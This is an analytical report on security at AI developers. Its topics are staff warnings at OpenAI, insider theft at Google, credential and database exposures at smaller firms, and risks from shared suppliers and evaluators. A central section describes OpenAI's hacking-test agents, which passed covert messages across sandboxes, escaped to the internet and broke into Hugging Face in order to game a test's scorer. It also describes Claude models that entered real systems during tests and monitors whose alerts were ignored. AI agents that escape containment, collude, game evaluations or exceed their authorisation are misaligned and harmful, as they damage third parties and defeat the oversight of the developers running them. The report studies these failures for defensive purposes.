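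The emails, which the Times saw, are harder to discount than a general complaint that OpenAI was careless, because the warning in them concerned monitoring during tests and the agents later broke out of a test. There are good reasons to discount the general complaint. Every large company has employees who want more security, and after a break-in some of them will always turn out to have been right, but managers can't act on every warning. Most of the people who spoke to reporters were anonymous, and some may have left on bad terms.

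### The files that Google lost

Google had one of the largest security organisations in the technology industry, but an employee still took its files. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account on Google's cloud service, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

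The files described the chips, networking hardware and software that let Google combine thousands of processors into a supercomputer for training and running large models. They contained no model that Ding could run. He told potential investors that he could build such a computer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The jury also heard evidence that he intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

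Google officials first learned of Ding's activity in December 2023, according to CBS News' *U.S. charges Chinese national with stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. That was about 19 months after the first uploads. While still employed by Google, he had discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and had founded another. Prosecutors said in 2024 that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office to make it look as if he were there when he was in China. Google learned only after he resigned that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*.

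Google said it had "strict safeguards" against such theft, and it probably did for many kinds of theft. But Ding was allowed to read the files, and his uploads appeared on the network as transfers between Google systems. To catch him, someone would have had to connect the uploads, the badge records and the trips to China. A large staff can do this only if it collects such records and assigns someone to compare them.

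The theft is more than three years old, so it is poor evidence of how well Google protects its files today. But it counts against a simple explanation of OpenAI's troubles, that the company grew too fast for its security staff to keep up. Google was a much older company, and it lost the same kind of know-how to one of its own employees.

### Whether speed beats security

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, has a different explanation. He wrote on X that competition is so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from the country's greatest adversaries.

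OpenAI's wealth does not refute his argument, which is about a shortage of time. The company could hire another hundred security engineers without slowing its research much. But some of their recommendations would slow it, such as reviewing every change to a sandbox, closing parts of the code to most researchers, or postponing a test until the monitoring is ready. Executives notice the harm from a delay as soon as a competitor releases a better model, but they may never learn of a theft. A rich company can therefore buy most of the security that requires only money and still neglect measures that take time.

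The email exchange about monitoring fits this argument closely, since the executives' answer concerned the release schedule rather than the budget.

OpenAI's conduct since then fits DePue's remark less well. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters's sources. In September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, and it later decided not to release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised. It did all this despite having competitors, so if DePue meant that companies like OpenAI are unable to slow down, he was wrong.

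He was closer to the truth about what such companies do before something goes wrong in public. The staff warnings went back to 2022, but Sottiaux did not move the engineers until the month after the Hacktron break-in and the attack on Hugging Face. A more charitable reading is that OpenAI had less worth stealing in 2022, and no AI model could then have helped three people break in within days. That may justify waiting to move a quarter of the engineers, but not leaving internal tools unreviewed, a problem that would probably have been easier to fix when the company was smaller.

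On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced plans for its "next internal security sprint". Researchers from Cathedral, the start-up that had recently entered Anthropic's systems, would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses alongside the company's own teams. OpenAI also more than quadrupled its rewards for critical flaws and offered up to $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional findings, according to the statement in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026). That maximum is about 26 times what Hacktron received.

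The announcement came after Reuters had asked for comment on the staff warnings, but work on the partnership had probably begun earlier, since such arrangements take more than a day. The larger rewards should attract more researchers. A sprint can find and repair a flaw, but it is less suited to the employees' complaints, because someone has to keep reviewing tools and restricting access to code after the sprint ends, even when the next release is late. Cathedral is also a weaker check than an auditor would be, because OpenAI chose it and works with it as a partner.

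### Capacity and priority

Poor security can come from a lack of capacity, where a company could not protect itself properly even if its leaders put security first, or from a lack of priority, where it has the people and money but uses them for something else. The two can look alike from outside, since in both cases warnings go unanswered and flaws stay open. The difference appears when the leaders decide to act. OpenAI took only hours to repair the flaws that Hacktron reported, and within weeks of a crisis it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. The 60-person laboratory could stop all its other work and still have nobody who had ever faced a professional attacker.

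Most of OpenAI's known security failures seem to have happened because it gave security too little priority. It could have restricted access to code, reviewed sandboxes and monitored tests. Other failures are harder to prevent. No company can inspect all the software it buys, and a determined insider can defeat a security staff that takes the threat seriously, as may have happened at Google.

More money or free security advice would therefore do little for OpenAI. Someone has to be able to insist on a delay, and Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told CBS News that developers currently decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. A security chief with the power to postpone a test until the monitoring was ready could have given the two employees a different answer, and OpenAI would not have needed to hire anyone.

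## Smaller AI developers: what is known about their security

Journalists, prosecutors and the companies themselves have described security at Anthropic and OpenAI in some detail. Smaller developers have had much less attention, and nobody seems to have published even how many security specialists they employ. Most of the direct evidence comes from security vendors that examined AI companies from outside and found something exposed.

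These vendors sell protection against the problems they report. Their individual findings are fairly easy to believe, since a leaked password can be tested. Their claims that the problems are common or alarming deserve more caution. The vendors can also tell us little about a company's internal practices, such as whether it vets its staff or limits access to its model weights.

### Credentials in public code

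In 2025 the cloud security company Wiz searched for leaked credentials at the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. All but a few had a presence on GitHub, and 65% of those had leaked credentials that Wiz could verify, according to its *Exposure Report*. Most of the credentials were keys and tokens, which work like passwords between programs. Anyone who finds one can use the service it belongs to until the company cancels it.

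Ordinary scanners mostly check a company's current public code. Wiz also searched old versions, automated job logs, and deleted copies of projects. It identified a company's staff, partly from their accounts on other sites, and searched their personal projects too. It also looked for the key formats of newer AI services, which other scanners often miss.

Some of the leaks were serious. One company, which did not allow Wiz to name it, had left a token in a deleted copy of a project that gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. For a company that keeps its weights secret, this is about as serious as a leak can be, because a thief with the token would not have to get past any other defences. Keys belonging to the same company's employees exposed the training data for many private models. At LangChain, which makes tools for building on language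 models, some leaked keys would have let a stranger manage the company's account on its own monitoring service.

Almost half of Wiz's reports about the leaks never reached the company concerned or got no response, and many companies had no official channel for them. Probably nobody was responsible for receiving such reports. A shortage of money can't explain the missing channels, because an email address for security reports costs almost nothing. LangChain and the speech company ElevenLabs, by contrast, fixed their leaks promptly.

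The 65% figure doesn't reflect how serious the leaks were, because it counts companies with any verified leak, whether that was a forgotten key in an employee's hobby project or a token that opens 1,000 models. The Forbes list also consists of successful companies, including Anthropic, and those with leaks were together worth more than $400 billion. Obscure companies might do worse because they have nobody to look for leaks, or better because they have less code to leak from.

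### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek became famous for R1, a cheap model that rivalled OpenAI's o1. The security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's internet-facing systems and within minutes found a database that required no password. Wiz had identified about 30 DeepSeek internet addresses, most of them harmless. Two also accepted connections on unusual ports (the numbered channels through which a server communicates), and these led to the database.

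The database held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January. They included users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of internal systems. A visitor could have run any command on the database and, depending on its settings, might have been able to copy passwords and files from the server. Wiz says it only listed the contents.

According to Engadget's *Security researchers found a big hole in DeepSeek's security*, Wiz was unsure whom to tell, so it wrote to every email address and LinkedIn profile it could find, and DeepSeek locked the database within 30 minutes. Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online* adds that DeepSeek, then a year old and reportedly without public relations staff, never replied. By the method Wiz later used, this would presumably count as a report with no response, even though DeepSeek fixed the fault. Some of the silent companies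 in the AI 50 study may also have fixed their faults without replying.

The database stayed open for half an hour after the warning, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows how long it had been open before. Satter's *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says* quotes Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, who thought the database was so easy to find that others had probably found it too. Engadget reports no evidence that anyone had. DeepSeek evidently had people who could close a database, but apparently nobody who regularly checked what the company was exposing to the internet.

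DeepSeek also shows that a developer's headcount, though a rough guide to how many people could work on defence, is a poor guide to what they have to defend. DeepSeek was a young company with a small staff compared with its American rivals, but its model was close to the best in the world and a sudden crowd of users was typing private information into it. It had published R1's weights; if it had kept them private, a company of the same size would have had to protect one of the most valuable files in the industry.

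The potential harm from a security breach can also grow much faster than a company's staff. A developer can finish a much more capable model, or gain millions of users, in a month in which it hires nobody. It would make more sense to judge its security needs by what its best unpublished model can do, whose data it holds, and what its keys and agents can reach than by the size of its staff. The same difficulty applies to laws that exempt small firms.

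### A million exposed services

The largest of these studies concerns AI software that organisations run on their own servers. Intruder, which sells scans of companies' internet-facing systems, searched public records of web certificates for addresses with names like "ai" or "llm", or the names of popular tools. Marr reports in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* that this search found just over two million hosts, with about a million services visible from the internet. Intruder set out to scan all of these services, and most of them may have been well protected. Marr gives counts for four tools.

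| Tool | Use | Visible from the internet | Open to strangers | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Running models on one's own machines | More than 5,200 | 1,652 | 31% |
| Langflow | Building agents and workflows | More than 300 | 25 | 8% |
| Flowise | Building agents and workflows | More than 2,650 | 92 | 3% |
| Open WebUI | Chatting with models | More than 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% |

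The shares differ so much between tools that the software's default settings are a more likely cause than carelessness alone. Intruder read the code of some projects and found that many require no login when first installed and put the first visitor straight into an account with full control. A busy team that gets such a tool working may never notice that it doesn't require a login.

For Ollama, Intruder sent the word "Hello" to each server that listed a model and counted those that answered. Some of the answers suggested that the servers handled medical questions or managed cloud systems. Across all servers, 518 models were connections to well-known commercial ones, so a stranger could have used them at someone else's expense and under someone else's name. Marr compares the 31% with the 18% that Cisco reported in September 2025 and sees a rising trend, but the two companies may have drawn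 their samples differently.

Intruder sampled installations of another tool and found that more than 90% had serious known flaws. When it checked again a week later, a new flaw had become known overnight, and no installation had the fix. That last result is a little unfair, since few organisations of any size patch software overnight, but it gives an idea of the pace a small team has to match.

This is only indirect evidence about AI developers. The open agent-building systems belonged to organisations in sectors such as government, marketing and finance, and Intruder did not sort operators by size. The study is most relevant to companies that build products on other people's models, because these companies often use the same tools. Some of the exposed servers may be decoys. The security company GreyNoise set up a fake server to see who would attack it, and TechRadar's *Hackers are going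 after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* reports that GreyNoise logged 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, which shows that attackers are looking for open AI systems regardless of who owns them.

Censys, another company that scans the internet, found that the number of exposed AI tools had risen by more than 60%, according to eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*. Attackers were already exploiting a flaw in one of these tools, LiteLLM, which passes requests to several model providers and so may hold a company's keys for each provider.

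Marr's boldest claim is that AI infrastructure is on average more vulnerable than any other software Intruder has investigated. In May 2026, The Hacker News published a version of the findings that was labelled as a partner contribution and ended by recommending Intruder's product. The counts in the table are probably sound, but Marr gives no figures for the other software, so the comparison can't be relied on until Intruder publishes them.

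### Whether smaller companies leak more

None of these studies was designed to compare small companies with large ones, but Wiz published two relevant details. The company with the smallest GitHub presence among those with leaks had 14 members and no public projects. The company with the largest presence among those without leaks had 28 members and 60 public projects, and Wiz credits it with managing its credentials well. This implies that every company with a larger presence had leaked something.

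Larger companies could be more likely to have a leak simply because they employ more people, even if their employees are equally careful. If each employee had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of leaving a working key in public, a company with 14 employees would have about a 25% chance of at least one leak, and a company with 100 would have about an 87% chance. A fair comparison would need the number of leaks per employee and some measure of how bad each one was. Wiz published neither, and membership of a GitHub account is only a rough guide to headcount.

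Surveys of businesses in general have a similar problem, because they record only the breaches and attacks that companies notice. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 42% of micro businesses and 46% of small ones reported a breach or attack in the previous year, against 65% of medium and 69% of large ones. Large businesses have more staff to deceive and more systems to attack, but they are also more likely to detect a breach or attack.

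Small organisations do worse than large ones in surveys that ask about resources rather than breaches. The World Economic Forum (2026) found that 46% of small organisations say they lack sufficient cybersecurity expertise, compared with 29% of large ones. Small organisations are also twice as likely to call their own resilience insufficient, according to the World Economic Forum's *Cyber-Enabled Fraud Is Now One of the Most Pervasive Global Threats* (2026). These figures are self-assessments, and probably few of the respondents were AI developers. They are still more useful here than the breach figures, because an organisation can know that it has no expert even if it hasn't detected an attack.

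So it is reasonable to believe that small developers have less capacity. Whether they lose more, relative to what they hold, is simply unknown.

### The cost of one desk

Some security measures cost nearly the same regardless of company size. Keeping one person at a monitoring desk day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, which requires 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for leave and sickness. Five people are 10% of a 50-person firm and 0.1% of a 5,000-person firm. The larger firm has more to watch and would probably hire more, but even fifty people would be 1% of its staff.

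With its 10%, the small firm gets one person to monitor for intrusions. It still needs someone to fix flaws, check suppliers and decide who may access the weights. It can save money by having its engineers take turns on call, which may be enough for the round-the-clock cover in RAND's SL2 benchmark if they are qualified. But this works only if the firm has a reliable alarm, and the engineer on call may never have dealt with an intruder.

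Wendy Nather, a security specialist, coined the term "security poverty line" to describe organisations that can't afford effective security, usually because they have little money for IT. *security poverty line and junk food* (2011), a post on her blog Idoneous Security, describes how they get stuck below that line. Their one IT employee is too busy with repairs and new installations to maintain what already works. They depend on outside suppliers and end up letting those suppliers make decisions about risk that the organisations ought to make themselves. They also can't divide sensitive duties between people.

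Nather also found that $2,000 would buy such an organisation mostly older, preventive technology, such as firewalls, antivirus software and a scanner, though the organisation couldn't afford to fix the problems the scanner listed. Monitoring was too expensive. Many of these organisations therefore keep patching what they have and do just enough to satisfy the auditor, whom they see as their most visible risk.

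The idea only partly fits AI developers. Nather was writing about places like dentists' offices and public agencies with old computers, whereas some AI start-ups have raised hundreds of millions of dollars. A 50-person developer with that much money could pay five people to staff a monitoring desk. Its founders may prefer to hire five more researchers, in which case the problem is their priorities, as it mostly was at OpenAI. A developer with little funding does lack the capacity.

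Nather later broadened the idea. According to a summary of her talk by Jisc, a British technology body for universities, security takes resources, expertise and capability, and capability includes enough influence to remove obstacles. Money does not always buy that influence. A small developer has little leverage over a large software vendor if it wants an unsafe setting changed. Nather also pointed out that most guidance is written for organisations above the line. In 2011 she had challenged her colleagues to say what a 50-person company should buy if it had an unlimited budget. The measures listed in RAND's levels answer part of that question for model weights, but the list does not cover how 50 people could operate them all.

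Medium-sized companies may be in a worse position than tiny ones. *All Those Companies that Can't Afford Dedicated Security*, a 2013 blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes a description of firms with a couple of hundred to a couple of thousand employees that have data attackers want but no dedicated security staff. Vendors also neglect these firms, because selling to them takes as much work as selling to a very large company. Schneier expected such firms to solve the problem by renting IT services, since a company whose email, payroll and customer records all sit with outside providers has hardly any infrastructure left to secure.

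Schneier's argument applies less well to AI developers, although they can also rent much of their security from cloud hosts. A laboratory that trains its own model still has to decide who can access the weights and training code. It also still holds the keys to the rented machines, and Wiz repeatedly found keys like these in public.

Physical protection has fixed costs too. Staffing one guard post at all hours takes five people, as many as a monitoring desk. AI companies began to need more protection in 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that San Francisco police had responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. In April someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's house, and five days later a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that an executive was going to be killed. Anthropic has had round-the-clock security since 2024 and keeps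 track of people whose behaviour worries it. The chief executive of Corgi, an AI insurance company with about 200 employees, hired extra security for the company's San Francisco café after someone vandalised its shuttle bus. Corgi does not train frontier models, so its case shows only that little-known AI companies face hostility too.

### What small companies have in their favour

Small companies have the advantage of fewer systems to protect and fewer employees who might betray them. In the invented example of leaked keys, the 14-person company was much less likely to have a leak than the 100-person one, simply because it had fewer people. Colleagues in a company that small may also notice sooner when someone behaves strangely.

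Being small helps less against insiders than against leaks, because insider risk depends on how many people can reach the valuable assets. A 5,000-person developer that gives 40 employees access to the weights has fewer potential thieves than a 60-person laboratory that gives everyone access. Small companies often give everyone access because employees cover for one another, and the organisations Nather described couldn't separate duties even when they wanted to. The laboratory could still restrict the weights to six people, though this would be less convenient. Anthropic's rule that two people must approve access would be harder to copy, because at least two qualified people would have to be available whenever anyone had a good reason to open the files.

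A second advantage is that a new company can start with good defaults. It has no twenty-year-old systems that are hard to replace. Nather thought moving to a clean new network with managed security was one of the few ways out of security poverty, and a start-up can begin with one. Requiring multifactor login from all ten employees in the first week is far easier than persuading 5,000 people to accept it later.

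But being new did not help DeepSeek, which left a database open when it was about a year old. Intruder's results suggest that this may be because some popular AI tools come with insecure default settings, which a young company may accept unchanged. A small company can have good settings if the toolmaker chose them, or if someone at the company knows enough to change the bad ones in the first week. Changing them takes an expert an afternoon and costs much less than a monitoring desk, so small developers have little excuse for neglecting it.

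The newest argument is that AI can now do security work that small companies could never afford to hire people for. Erik Bernhardsson, a co-founder of the AI infrastructure company Modal, said in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) that his company uses models to partly replace expensive security consultants. Jean-Denis Greze, a co-founder of the assistant start-up Town, said that continuous monitoring used to cost more than it was worth but no longer did. Another founder had seen the models mostly fix flaws in older systems, which gives some support to the idea that new companies have fewer flaws to fix.

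If Greze is right, a 50-person firm can replace a monitoring desk with software that reads the logs all night and costs far less than five salaries. The evidence so far is the word of a few founders, who work in AI and have reasons to be enthusiastic about it. None of them gave figures for attacks caught or missed. Small companies may also have to wait for the best tools, as Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview suggests.

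Attackers have the same help. Bernhardsson said that someone can now exploit a vulnerability within a few hours. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Amazon's investigators considered him unsophisticated. He looked for management ports open to the internet and weak passwords without a second factor, and the investigators did not see him exploit any flaws in the devices' software.

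Small companies used to have some protection because few people would bother to attack them. A campaign like this one removes that protection, since trying one more address takes the attacker almost no effort. Defending against it also takes little effort, since an automated scan would find an open port or a missing second factor, and closing the gap needs no specialist. For mistakes like the one that exposed DeepSeek's database, AI could therefore help small developers more than it helps their attackers, if the developers use it and act on the results.

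AI is less likely to close the gap in protecting valuable weights. The attackers there are crime syndicates and states, which can also buy AI and have experienced people to direct it. When an automated monitor detects something unusual at night, the company still needs someone who can tell whether it is an attack and who has the authority to cut off a service that customers are using. The company could let an agent make that decision alone, but the agent would then have the power to shut down the business, and someone would have to monitor the agent.

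## The Hugging Face break-in and shared suppliers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a smaller AI company whose platform much of the sector uses to store and share models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this, and OpenAI took more than a week to find out what they had done.

### From a test to an attack

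The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full hacking ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block hacking in its commercial products, and it relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI, most of the activity came from a research model that it never meant to release and had trained to be very persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

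Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and some were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that the sandboxes all drew software packages from one internal service, and they used it to leave one another messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, although all of them should have been isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

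By 9 July, agents had found flaws in the shared service that let them reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, the agents used both exposed credentials and weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed uploaded data. They gained administrative access across several clusters less than 13 hours after first running code on a single machine there.

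According to METR, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. They could already produce the answers, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never built that check. An early account in Fortune (2026) had instead described the agents as looking for the test's answers.

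On either account, the agents chose Hugging Face because of what other organisations might have stored there. Attackers can therefore target a shared supplier even when they have no interest in its own secrets.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for services such as its cloud accounts and internal messaging. They took little customer data. Hugging Face's later account, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, lists five datasets that appear to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test, plus technical records of some search queries. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models or software packages. The agents altered one private code repository, but the change never reached a released product.

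The break-in is poor evidence of how much harm the same access could do, because the agents wanted a test score. An attacker who wanted to tamper with the models or software that other developers download would have started with access to several clusters and some of the company's code.

### Who noticed, and who acted

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission |
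| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, but staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the shared package service, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after blocking the flaws it knows about |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion earlier that week, announces it without knowing whose agents were responsible |
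| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion has affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to the connection with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

The two companies made the connection through stolen credentials. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack.

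OpenAI's monitoring tools did better than the people who had to act on the alerts. On 27 June the responders traced the suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board, but they let the run continue. A week later they found that agents had gained administrator control of the service, yet the hacking tests resumed within two days. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp the importance of the message board at the time. It accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

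A bigger security staff might not have changed this. Someone had to recognise that agents communicating across sealed sandboxes was a reason to stop, and be willing to delay the tests.

### What Hugging Face could do for itself

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives no figure for the company's security staff, so its capacity has to be judged from what it did. The company used language models to sort through security alerts, and this system distinguished the intrusion from routine alerts. Its teams worked around the clock to close the weaknesses, rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials. It also hired outside forensic specialists, reported the attack to the police and advised users to replace their access keys.

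That is much more than DeepSeek seems to have had in early 2025. But the attack spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Before then it probably lacked reliable weekend cover, which is one of the first things a company without a fully staffed monitoring desk gives up.

The agents left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct what had happened in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work, because a request full of real attack commands looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or a victim. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company.

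Hugging Face's business includes running models, so it could switch during the investigation. A 50-person company that builds on someone else's model would have had to find suitable hardware first. One reader of the disclosure asked whether firms with few processors should try to prepare for this. Another replied that four small machines would be enough, but gave no test results. AI may be an unreliable substitute for security staff whom small companies cannot afford, because a commercial model may refuse to help during an attack. Some providers relax these restrictions for approved security researchers, as Anthropic did for the team that broke into OpenAI, but a company would need to arrange this in advance.

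### Outside checks and open questions of liability

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help verify its technical findings. It also let two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days at its offices with access to about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

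This was a real outside check, but METR acknowledged its limits. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account. The investigators' remit covered what the agents under investigation did, but not OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. So no independent party has publicly confirmed that the new sandboxes would contain such agents. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to assess whether a developer's countermeasures would address the root causes, and it concedes that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

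Hugging Face was the first to suffer from the attack. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier, however, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the US computer fraud law. He compared the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread across the early internet. The cases differ because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI's test was supposed to stay inside its own. But a law that depends mainly on intent gives a victim little help when the intruder is an agent whose owner did not know what it was doing.

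### One evaluator, several developers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet through an outside firm's test environment and then entered a real organisation's systems. Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents across six of them. The earliest dated from April. The State of AI adds that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion.

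Irregular, the security company that employs three of the *AI Security Priorities* authors, was the outside partner in the misconfigured tests. The problem affected tests for several large developers. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI has said incidents involving Irregular were separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

Someone had left internet access open, so Claude did not have to break out as OpenAI's agents did. The models were told to attack a fictional target and were wrongly told that they had no internet access. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic thinks the models may have explained away evidence that they had reached real systems, and faults them for taking harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

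Developers have good reasons to share an evaluator. Few firms can test whether a model is a competent hacker, and a small developer could not build its own team to do so. But if several developers rely on one firm's test environment, a single wrong setting can expose outsiders to all their models at once, with the usual safeguards switched off. Irregular's security expertise didn't prevent this. Public bodies face this risk too. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

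Anthropic says that its internal security did not contribute to the July disclosures. That is a fair account of its own networks but a less fair one of its supervision, because Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and had generally checked only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. It could have discovered the April incident months earlier by reading its own records.

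Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside evaluators, then asked every organisation that runs such tests with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Evaluators would use a sealed sandbox and verify its settings before every test. They would also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for another way to complete it, and monitor the model closely enough to stop a run that goes out of bounds. Anthropic's post describes commitments but no audits, so it is hard to know how well evaluators will keep them. An evaluator with several customers could also end up following several sets of rules.

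### Contractors with the wrong key

Data-labelling vendors supply people who write and rate the examples that developers use to train models. In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic that contractors at such vendors were using its models for things other than their assigned work. According to The Next Web, a few had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to the models. The models they could reach included the restricted Claude Mythos Preview.

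The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not obtain model weights or customer data. VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* (2026) reports that the online forum group's access to Mythos also involved a vendor and began on 7 April. This may or may not be the same event.

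The contractors' key was part of a larger gap. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic did not run its biological-weapons filters on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging. Many of the vendors that vetted the users could not have screened out even someone with basic technical training who wanted to make a known type of weapon. Anthropic now thinks such a person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

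Little harm seems to have followed. Anthropic had a model search the 133 million exchanges for dangerous biological content, and it flagged 1,197 conversations. More than half came from Anthropic's own teams, and most of the rest from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Still, the company had not treated these platforms as a source of risk in its first Risk Report, published in February.

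### When protection depends on a partner

*Interdependent Security* (2003), by Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal, explains why firms in such a position may underinvest in security. In one example, an airline that screens every bag its own passengers check in can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that screens nothing.

An invented example with two identical firms shows how this affects their choices. A breach costs a firm 100, and protection costs it 16. An unprotected firm has a 0.2 chance of a direct breach. Protection removes that risk but does nothing against attackers who come through the other firm. If the other firm is unprotected, there is a 0.3 chance that attackers come through it. This can be higher than the 0.2 chance of a direct breach because some attackers pass through a firm without harming it.

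If the partner is protected, a firm that goes without protection expects to lose 0.2 × 100 = 20. Protection costs 16, so it is worth buying.

If its partner is unprotected, a firm that protects itself pays 16 and still expects to lose 0.3 × 100 = 30 from a breach through the partner, for a total of 46. Without protection, it expects to lose 20 from a direct breach, plus 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 24 from cases where it avoids a direct breach but suffers one through its partner. The total is 44, so the firm saves 2 by leaving itself unprotected.

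| Expected cost to one firm | Partner protected | Partner unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Firm buys protection | 16 | 46 |
| Firm does not | 20 | 44 |

A firm gains less from protecting itself when it has a careless partner. Preventing a direct breach is worth 20 to a firm that is otherwise safe, but only 14 to a firm with a 30% chance of suffering the same loss through a partner. With two such partners, it is worth about 10.

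As a result, two outcomes are stable, one in which both firms have protection and one in which neither does, because neither firm gains by switching alone. In the second, each firm expects to lose 44, although each would pay only 16 if both bought protection. Subsidising one firm is enough to escape this outcome. If a large customer paid 3 of one firm's 16, protection would cost that firm 13, less than the 14 it saves, so it would buy protection whatever its partner did. The partner would then gain by paying the full 16 itself.

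### How well the model fits

The data-labelling vendors fit the example fairly well. Anthropic's vetting of its own staff protected it less while someone it would have rejected could reach its models through a vendor. But the losses were less evenly split than in the example. A vendor that hires the wrong person may lose a contract, while the developer, and possibly the public, suffers the rest of the damage. The vendor therefore has less reason to pay for screening than either firm in the example, and the developer has more. Anthropic can afford to pay for screening and can require it in a contract. A small developer using the same vendor probably can't, but it might benefit from the screening Anthropic paid for.

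The model also applies to Hugging Face and its users, because a user who leaks a key endangers the platform and, through it, other users. Some users had left their credentials in public, and OpenAI's agents used such credentials in the break-in. The same sort of mistake exposed the Hugging Face token that Wiz found in a deleted copy of a project.

The model does not fit the relationship between Hugging Face and OpenAI well. In the example, danger spreads from the firm that has not paid for protection. OpenAI had paid for a great deal of protection, but measures against intruders do not necessarily contain a company's own agents. The attack began at OpenAI because it was running powerful agents with their safeguards off.

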